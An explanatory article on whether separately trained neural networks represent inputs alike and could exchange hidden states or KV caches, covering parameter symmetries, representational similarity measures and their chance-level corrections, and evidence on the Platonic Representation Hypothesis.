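# Whether separately trained neural networks represent the world alike and can exchange internal states

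## Internal states, and why one network cannot simply read another's

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal states. Separately trained networks, which start from different random values and do not descend from a common network, often organise these states in similar ways, and some researchers think the similarity grows as networks become more capable. If they are right, AI systems that now exchange text might exchange internal states instead. But similarity alone would not make this possible, because two networks can compute exactly the same function and still be unable to use each other's internal states, as an example with only two neurons can show.

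### One sentence through a language model

What a layer computes depends on its weights, which start as random numbers and are adjusted by training in many small steps until the network's outputs are good. An activation is any number or vector the network computes on the way from input to output. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

Pythia-70m is a small language model from a family of open models by the research group EleutherAI. Given the text "The capital of France is", its tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. The length of this vector is called the model's width. Researchers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole text or an image.

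The five vectors then pass through six layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token alone. Both add their results to the token's running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, so the five-token sentence produces thirty hidden states. The vector for "is" starts as the same embedding in every sentence. By the later layers it has to carry whatever the model took from "capital" and "France", because the model predicts the next word from it.

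For attention, each layer computes three more vectors from each token's hidden state, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more the corresponding value contributes to the result. Several attention heads, each with its own weights, do this in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In the example, the cache holds a key and a value for each of the five tokens at each of the six layers.

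Which states exist depends on what the model is doing. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways for language models to exchange internal states, separates two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces hidden states and cache entries for every token. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, so each step computes hidden states for only the newest token and adds to the cache. To produce a token, the model converts the last token's final hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one entry, presumably "Paris".

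A model that receives this answer as text gets only the word, without the runner-up candidates or their probabilities, and has to compute its own internal states from it. Liu calls this conversion from internal states to text and back the language bottleneck. Latent communication avoids it by passing embeddings, hidden states or KV caches from the sender to the receiver. A hidden state takes up far more bits than a token, but the receiver may not be able to use all of them.

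### Two neurons in the wrong order

Suppose network A has a layer of two neurons with activations a and b, and its output is 2a + 5b. Network B is the same network with the two neurons swapped, so its first neuron has the incoming weights of A's second, and its second has those of A's first. B's output is therefore 5 times its first neuron's activation plus 2 times its second's.

For some input, A's state is (3, 1) and its output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. The same input puts B in the state (1, 3), and its output is also 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. No test of behaviour could tell the two networks apart. But copying A's state into B unchanged gives 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17, because the meaning of a number in a hidden layer comes from the weights that act on it next. Swapping the two numbers before passing them to B gives 11 again.

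The same holds at any size. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged, and their first example is reordering neurons. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes a layer's output as a sum with one term per neuron, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Two neurons can be ordered in two ways, ten in 3,628,800, and 512 in more than 10^1166. Training starts from random weights and does not favor any of these orders.

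Rescaling neurons, like reordering them, can change a network's activations without changing the function it computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive sums on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's function the same.

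In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, one can even rotate the whole residual stream without changing the function the network computes. Every part of a layer multiplies its input from the stream by a weight matrix, so if everything that enters the stream is rotated and those matrices are rotated to match, the two changes cancel. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes this as (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, where h is the hidden state, Q the rotation and W the weights that act on h next. A numerical check in the same paper confirms the equality to about 10^-14, and also that the function changes if the weights stay as they were. Normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state before a layer uses it, does not prevent this. The common variant RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its length, which no rotation alters, and *Generalized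 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite the other main variant, LayerNorm, in terms of RMSNorm.

The table applies each change to network A. For the rotation, the two numbers represent a tiny residual stream, because rotating the activations of ReLU neurons would generally change what the network computes.

| Network | Output weights | Own state for this input | Own output | Output if A's state (3, 1) arrives raw |
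|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5 | (3, 1) | 11 | 11 |
| Neurons swapped (B) | 5, 2 | (1, 3) | 11 | 17 |
| First neuron scaled up tenfold | 0.2, 5 | (30, 1) | 11 | 5.6 |
| State rotated by a quarter turn | −5, 2 | (−1, 3) | 11 | −13 |

KV caches are, if anything, harder for another network to read. The attention a token receives depends only on how well queries match keys. Zhao and colleagues show that, under the standard attention formula, any invertible matrix can therefore transform a head's keys without changing the attention, provided the queries are transformed to compensate. The values can be transformed in a similar way, and the order of the heads is arbitrary.

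### What training does in practice

All of this proves only that coordinates may differ between networks, not that they do. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine versions of Pythia-70m that EleutherAI had trained with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder to one of them. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few entries from a learned dictionary and rebuilds the state from those entries. A score of 1 means a perfect rebuild, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average state. On the hidden states of the other eight versions, the autoencoder scored between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. It scored below zero from the third layer on, so for most of the network's depth it did worse than guessing the average.

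McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, using one batch of text that both had processed. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were about as large as random ones. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations in 512 dimensions.

This looks like the two-neuron example at full scale, but the rebuild scores may be misleading. In a companion test on a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters, McCann's autoencoders also rebuilt random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. A good rebuild therefore shows that the rotation gave the cloud of states the right position and shape, and perhaps little more. A better test is whether the same dictionary entry becomes active on the same tokens in both models. For the Pythia models, that correlation averaged between 0.01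 and 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The models do share structure, and a rotation uncovers a good part of it, but a correlation of 0.44 is too low to support McCann's summary that such models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. Results from nine tiny models of one design also don't settle what happens between large models of different designs.

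Models with different designs often present more basic obstacles. Hidden states of width 512 do not fit into a model of width 4,096. If one model has six layers and the other forty, someone has to decide which layer of the receiver should take the output of the sender's fourth layer. Different tokenizers may split the same sentence into five tokens and seven, so the states cannot be paired one to one. Models also differ in how they encode a token's position. Many current ones rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a cached key carries a position that may be wrong in the receiver's context. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) simplifies the problem by staying within one model family, where both models share a tokenizer. It uses a trained matrix and offset to move directions from a smaller model's hidden states into a larger model.

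Two real models also differ in a way that no conversion of format can repair. Unlike A and B, they do not compute the same function, so one may lack a distinction that the other represents.

### Copies, relatives and strangers

This difficulty depends mostly on how the two models are related. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a state from one fits the other without conversion. Two models can also be fine-tuned, or trained further, from the same base model, as when a developer turns it into both a chat model and a mathematics model. They keep its architecture and usually its tokenizer, and they start from the same coordinates. Separately trained models share coordinates only by accident.

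There is direct evidence that directions in a model's hidden states partly survive fine-tuning. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to those states to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports the results of moving steering vectors that improve mathematical performance, unchanged, between versions of the same model. In three base models, vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned version produced 28% to 74% of the gain that the base model's own vectors produced. McCann moved steering vectors unchanged between separately trained Pythia-70m models and found that they disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from, as a push in an arbitrary direction would.

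An internal state that is compatible with both a base model and its fine-tuned version may still have different effects in each. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to revise an earlier step. It found that a direction computed from the base model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as one computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction triggered it in the base model, so the direction was present before fine-tuning, but only the fine-tuned model used it to backtrack.

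The boundaries between the three cases are less sharp than the names suggest. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m training run, and an autoencoder fitted to one stage scored −0.86 on the other, so a shared ancestor helps little if most of the training came after the split. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which is about detecting whether two models share an ancestor, proves that rotating a language model's weights throughout can leave its outputs unchanged. A rotated copy is still a copy by descent, but its raw states are as incompatible with the original's as those of an unrelated network until someone undoes the rotation.

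### Why shared weights matter

The best-known argument that it matters whether networks are related is about learning, and comes from Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Hinton calls a brain, or an analogue computer that exploits the quirks of its own hardware, mortal because its knowledge dies with it. A younger one can acquire that knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, and in Hinton's words, "education is a slow and painful process". A digital model can run as thousands of identical copies, which learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes.

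Hinton put the advantage over people at "millions of times" in the abstract of a 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. An interview passage in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* gives some of the arithmetic, saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That figure measures the size of the update, not how much of it is new to the other copies, so the ratio is loose. The mechanism is still sound, but it works only because the networks are copies. If we average networks A and B from above weight by weight, assuming ReLU neurons, each neuron in the result computes 2, the mean of 3 and 1, and both output weights become 3.5. The output is then 14, although A and B each gave 11.

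Models from different companies are thus in much the same position as people. They can exchange text, or one can train on the other's outputs, which is the slow education Hinton described. Latent communication would give them another route, though a narrower one than Hinton's, because a hidden state or a KV cache carries what a model has computed about the current text and doesn't change the receiver's weights.

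Researchers can test whether two particular models can exchange internal states in stages, each stricter than the last. The simplest test compares their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they scale, defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. Similarity scores compare which inputs lie close together under two such functions, whatever the coordinates. A high score does not yet provide a working connection. Stitching tests one by feeding the output of one frozen network's early layers through a small trained layer into the late layers of another, and checking whether the combined network still performs well. A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change. A stricter test is whether a translation holds for inputs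 and tasks that were not used to fit it, and a stricter one still is whether one language model can act on another's states in the middle of a problem. Even if the receiver then answers more questions correctly, the improvement may come from the extra trained parts, so an experimenter has to send it mismatched messages, produced for different questions, and see whether the gain disappears. A connection that passes that test still has to be compared with text, which the two models could already exchange.

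## Measuring how alike two networks' representations are

To compare two networks' representations, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs and records the vector each one computes for each input. Each network's vectors form a table with one row per input. Row 7 in both tables belongs to the same sentence or photograph, but the columns do not correspond, because the coordinates of a hidden layer are arbitrary. A similarity measure uses the matching rows to reduce the two tables to a single score.

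To compare two networks, a researcher must choose the inputs, a way to get one vector per input, the layers to compare and a similarity measure, and then find out what score two unrelated networks would get. Most of the research has been on the similarity measure, but the other choices can matter as much and are easier to overlook.

### Inputs, vectors and layers

It is hard to tell whether a choice of inputs is good, because usually nobody knows how similar two representations really are. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used a case with a known answer. Phoneticians can place each vowel of a language on a plane by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which gives the distances between vowels without any neural network. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how well 27 representations reproduced these distances in fifteen languages. Some representations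 came from trained speech models, some came from untrained networks, and others were simple spectral features, which involve no learning.

The trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher than the spectral features, but this advantage depended heavily on the choice of vowels. Two random draws of five from the 28 English vowel categories would give advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage itself. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the result by only 0.005. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make weak representations look better than they are.

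These magnitudes hold for vowels, and some hold only for English. Still, two language models could easily arrange their representations of animals alike and those of legal terms differently. Someone who wants two models to exchange states about mathematics problems should compare them on mathematics problems.

Because language models may split the same sentence into different tokens, researchers usually reduce each text to one vector. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models, uses the hidden state of the last input token. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) averages over all tokens. The model uses the last token's state to predict the next word, while an average probably carries more information about the topic of the text, so the two methods may give different results. Most measures also require centring,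 which means subtracting each column's average from that column.

Researchers can compare layers at the same relative depth, such as the third of six and the twentieth of forty. Many studies instead compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This is understandable, since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, but it raises the score even for unrelated models.

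### What each measure compares

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures. They differ mainly in which changes to a table leave the score unchanged. For example, a measure that depended on the order of neurons would wrongly give the two-neuron networks A and B a low score.

Of these measures, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores the most kinds of difference between networks. It finds a weighted sum of network A's activations and a weighted sum of network B's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the average of these correlations. Any invertible linear change to either network's activations, such as a rotation or a rescaling of single neurons, leaves the score the same. The argument for ignoring these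 changes is that the next layer's weights could undo them.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on measures, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), whose scores don't change under any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. If a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, every such measure gives the same score whatever the network has learned. This is because some weighted sum of the layer's neurons can reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs. For example, if 1,000 sentences have linearly independent vectors in two models of width 4,096, comparing the models on those sentences with CCA gives no information about how alike they are.

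Two variants are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the directions along which a network's vectors vary most, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to what is left. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that matter most in the first network's activations, so the score can change when the two networks are swapped. Its weights also depend on individual neurons, so even a rotation can change the score.

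Procrustes distance is stricter than CCA. To compute it, researchers rotate or reflect one table to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measure the distance that remains, min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. McCann used this kind of fit between Pythia models. If the tables differ in width, researchers can pad the narrower one with columns of zeros. Stretching a table along a single direction changes the distance, as does a difference in overall scale unless researchers remove it first.

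The remaining measures compare how the inputs relate to one another inside each network, without aligning the two tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in network A and in network B, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists, so only the order of the distances matters. Rotating a network's representations doesn't change the score when RSA uses Euclidean or cosine distance, but it can when RSA uses correlation distance, another common choice.

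Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. In its usual linear form, for centred tables X and Y, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in an equivalent form. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in network A, and YYᵀ contains the same for network B. The numerator multiplies each entry of one matrix by the matching entry of the other and adds up the results, and the denominator rescales the sum so that it cannot exceed 1. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one network also have a large one in the other. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the coordinates does not change it, and neither does multiplying a whole table by a constant.

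Stretching a representation along one direction changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions of largest variation. In their tests, CKA could match the layers of such networks to each other, while CCA could not. But rescaling a ReLU neuron also stretches one direction, so it changes CKA even when the network still computes the same function. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations vary independently and by equal amounts. If such a rescaling makes one neuron's activations ten times larger, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.71. The problem is worse for the keys in a KV cache, because any invertible linear change to them can leave the network's computation unchanged.

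The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses the least information. For each input i, one finds the k inputs with the closest vectors in network A, N_A(i), and the k closest in network B, N_B(i). The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

This score depends only on which other inputs are nearest to each input, not on how near they are or how the more distant inputs are arranged.

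### Six inputs on a line

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose networks A and B each have a layer with a single neuron. For six inputs, A's neuron outputs 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, which form three close pairs. B's neuron swaps the second and third pairs, so its outputs for the same inputs are 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11.

Every input's nearest neighbour is still its partner, so the nearest-neighbour score at k = 1 is 1. Computing CKA starts with subtracting the mean, 10.5, from all positions. The dot product of the two columns is then 201.5, and each column's dot product with itself is 401.5. With one neuron per network, CKA is the square of the ratio of these two numbers, (201.5 / 401.5)² ≈ 0.25. The table gives the other scores for the same six inputs. Its Procrustes score uses the similarity conversion from Gröger and colleagues, which is 1 minus the remaining distance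 divided by the size of the second table.

| Measure | What leaves the score unchanged | Score for the six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | anything that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours | 0.50 |
| CCA | any invertible linear change | 0.50 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | anything that keeps the order of the distances | 0.32 |
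| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, reordering, uniform scaling | 0.25 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation, reflection, reordering | 0.00 |

CKA can also be high when the neighbour score is low. Suppose network A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and another four at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and network B swaps the two middle inputs of each group. Every input then has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks, so the score at k = 1 is 0. CKA is still 0.999, because it depends almost entirely on the large gap between the groups. Only a CKA of exactly 1 guarantees identical neighbours, because all distances then agree up to a common factor.

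All of these scores are correct, and which one matters depends on how the two networks will be used. In the six-input example, a linear adapter could not translate A's states into B's, because no straight-line formula maps 0 to 0, 10 to 20 and 20 to 10. But a method that only had to find the most similar known input would work perfectly.

### Similarity by chance

Raw CKA is often far above zero even for two networks with nothing in common, which should score zero. Let X and Y be tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n rows and d columns. The dot product of a row with itself is the sum of d squares, each averaging 1, so it is about d. The dot product of two different rows is the sum of d products, each averaging 0, so it averages 0, with a typical size of √d.

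In the numerator of CKA, the products that involve different rows largely cancel out, and the n products of rows with themselves contribute about nd². Nothing cancels in the denominator, because all the terms are squares. The products of rows with themselves again contribute nd², and the roughly n² pairs of different rows contribute d each. Raw CKA is therefore about nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d). All of this similarity arises because every input resembles itself in both networks.

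With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, two unrelated networks would score 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions and the same number of inputs, they would score 0.8. Lowering the score to 0.1 requires about nine times as many inputs as dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version of the formula for unequal widths. Under that version, random states of width 512 and 4,096 would score 0.52 on 1,000 inputs. Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level is usually lower than the formula predicts, but it still grows with width.

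Murphy and colleagues also showed that the problem can mislead researchers who use real data. They compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain responses to the same pictures. Raw CKA scores were almost as high when the recordings were shuffled as when they were correctly ordered, and for magnetic recordings the two scores were equal. They recommend debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. It gave zero for shuffled and random data and a small positive score for the correctly ordered brain scans, but it showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings.

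Width also inflates the scores of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two representations share part of their signal, the raw score approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true CKA is lower, say 0.25.

The nearest-neighbour score has this problem much less. In two unrelated networks, the k neighbours of an input are independent random draws from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected share in common is k / (n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01 at any width. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated data, because its lists contain only pairs of different inputs. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent under appropriate centring, but chance affects their usual forms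 very differently.

Picking the best-scoring pair of layers also inflates scores. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for M pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Going from two layers per model to 128 raises the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384 but multiplies the second term by only 2.6. That can still matter when the differences of interest are small. In the vowel study, reporting each speech model at its best layer accounted for 46% of its margin over single-layer representations.

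### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one correction for both problems, which they call null calibration. It works with any similarity measure, because it estimates the chance level from the data instead of deriving it from a formula. For a single pair of layers, the steps are:

1. Compute the score s for the two tables in their correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's vector in A now stands opposite the vector of a random input in B, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, at least 200.
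3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take as the threshold τ the value that 95% of them do not exceed. For K = 200, this is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For a measure with a maximum other than 1, that maximum replaces the 1.

If the threshold is 0.51, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.18, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. One can also report a p-value, calculated by adding 1 to the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s and dividing the sum by K + 1. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

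The method works because shuffling destroys only the pairing of the rows and leaves each table's width, scale and spread unchanged. Any similarity that remains after the shuffle cannot come from the two networks representing the same inputs similarly.

When a study reports the best match among many layers, the correction must also account for the search. One applies the same shuffle to all layers of network B, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and records the highest. The highest scores from K such shuffles then replace the shuffled scores in step 3. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then picked the best, the result still rose with the number of layers.

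The researchers tested the method on artificial data with no real similarity, using between 128 and 4,096 inputs and between 128 and 2,048 dimensions. Raw scores rose with the number of dimensions for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at zero, even for data with many extreme values. The false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. When the researchers added a common signal to both tables, the method detected stronger signals more often. To test the layer problem, they used two artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers of random numbers and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated one did not.

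For CKA, the corrected scores also closely match those of the debiased version, which suggests that both corrections remove the same error. The computation is fast because shuffling only relabels the rows and columns of an existing similarity matrix. With 200 shuffles, a pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for the nearest-neighbour score on an old graphics card.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten sentences from each of a hundred documents, the shuffling has to account for which sentences share a document, or the threshold may be too low.

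A more serious limitation, in my judgement of the evidence, would be to treat a score above the threshold as proof of similar learning.

 

Such a score shows that the two networks have something in common, but the similarity may come from the inputs. In the vowel study, untrained networks already reached a median score of 0.50 against the known arrangement of the vowels, compared with 0.85 for the spectral features and 0.90 for the trained speech models. Shuffling would correctly count that 0.50 as real similarity, but none of it comes from training, so an untrained copy of each network is a useful second baseline. The choice of baseline strongly affects the claim that bigger models converge, because much of the convergence measured by CKA disappears after calibration.

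### Testing the measures themselves

One can also test a measure on networks with known differences. The broadest such test is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. In four of its six tests, the researchers know from the design which representations should be more alike. For three of these, they trained some models on random labels instead of correct ones, gave some a shortcut (a feature in the training data that gives away the answer), or varied how much they altered the training data. The fourth checks whether neighbouring layers score higher than distant ones. The other two tests check whether a measure gives lower scores to models that differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions.

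No measure did best for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity ranked first for image models. It is closely related to the nearest-neighbour score, and it divides the number of neighbours the two networks share by the number of inputs that are neighbours in either network.

Even a measure that ranks first on one test may do poorly on others. In one example, using the language model BERT and a dataset of film reviews, CKA scored 0.96 out of a perfect 1 for ordering the layers, but only 0.59 for separating models by how random their training labels were and 0.38 for separating them by the shortcuts they relied on. Its correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06. On an image model, CKA separated both kinds of groups perfectly. The benchmark covers only the last hidden layers of classification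 models, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers of a large language model, where an exchange of states might take place.

Small details of preparation also affected the results. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researcher first scales each table to the same overall size. For one graph model, the scaled version correlated at 0.63 with differences in the models' predictions, and the unscaled version at −0.18.

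Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, instead tested how well similarity measures can tell families of image models apart. They compared 35 models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether training used labels. Their main statistic, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching (which pairs up individual neurons), 3.03 for Procrustes, and only 2.02 for linear predictivity, which measures how well the best linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's.

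RSA performs best here but does not stand out in ReSi, presumably because the two studies use different criteria. Wu and colleagues note that their criterion rests on the intuition that models of one family should resemble each other more than they resemble other models. That criterion may even favor the wrong measures for connecting two models. Linear predictivity separates families poorly because a flexible linear map can compensate for many of the differences between them, which is exactly what an adapter has to do.

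The choice of measure may also matter less than these rankings suggest. In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained and other control networks, the correlations fell to 0.78 to 0.91. A sensible report would therefore give at least one measure of overall arrangement and one of neighbourhoods, with the inputs, layers and chance level for each.

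### Why a high score does not make a state usable

Even a perfectly calibrated score compares only two tables of numbers, and a network may depend on a part of its state that hardly affects the score. Suppose the hidden states of networks A and B each vary equally along ten directions and have a tenth of that variance along an eleventh, and that B's yes-or-no answer depends on the eleventh. If the two networks agree fully on the ten directions but have unrelated values along the eleventh, their CKA is 0.999 given enough inputs, even though A's states contain nothing that would help B answer correctly.

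A low score doesn't prove the opposite either. Rescaling the ReLU neuron lowered CKA to 0.71, but an adapter could undo that change exactly by dividing one number by ten. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed a network to raise or lower CKA almost at will without altering the network's behaviour.

Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference. They also note that similar outputs can come from different representations, and that a high similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared all 91 pairs of its 14 language models and found that, in the words of its subtitle, they "agree on representations but disagree on reasoning".

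The underlying problem is that similarity scores, unlike stitching, are computed without running B's later layers on A's states. *NinaXander* (2026), which tries to combine frozen language models of different architectures, therefore relies mainly on stitching and uses CKA only as a secondary indicator.

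## Testing whether more capable models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that networks represent things more and more alike as they become more capable, a trend that a single similarity score can't show. If the hypothesis is right, the most capable AI systems will be the easiest to connect, and a connection that fails today may work between later models.

### The hypothesis and its first evidence

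Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the type of data, such as text or images). They reason that a photograph of a red ball and a sentence about that ball both come from the same event in the world, and that a network has to capture something about such events to model either kind of data well enough. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should therefore end up arranging what they represent in the same way. Huh and colleagues call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things.

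This combines two claims, that networks become more alike and that they converge on a model of reality. Similarity scores can support only the first. Networks might also grow alike because developers train them on the same web pages and copy each other's designs. Huh and colleagues themselves list researchers' shared preferences and hardware as possible causes.

Their first experiment covered 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by average performance on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which tests how well a model adapts to new image tasks. Within each group, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score between models on photographs of places. Models in the higher-performing groups had more similar representations.

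The second experiment compared vision models with language models. These cannot take the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each image, the score measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted ordinary web text. Language models with higher agreement also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

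The agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. They found a partial explanation in the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. The scores rose when they used more detailed captions.

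### The trend after calibration

More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, and both raise some similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 image-caption pairs with null calibration. They tested 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. For each pairing, they took the best match among all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and included that search in the calibration.

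For linear CKA, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability rank fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Capability rank accounted for about 74% of the variance in linear CKA before calibration, but only about 20% after it.

The networks agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how near those neighbours are. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They also found that larger video models agreed more with language models on neighbours, but calibrated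 CKA showed no trend with capability.

The Aristotelian version refines the original claim rather than refuting it. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on all neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The 2024 experiments also relied mainly on the nearest-neighbour score, the measure whose trend survived. The stronger reading, in which whole representations converge, lost support. It had raised hopes that advanced systems would become easier to compare and combine, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works. The article also reports that the researchers contacted the original authors before publication and got a "very constructive" response.

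### A pool of 15 million items

In a pool of only 1,024 images, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours because the pool contains nothing closer, and its caption might have the same neighbours for the same reason. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when closer matches are available. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to one million and then 15 million.

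Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Agreement can fall even when both models choose reasonably. With more cars to choose from, a vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

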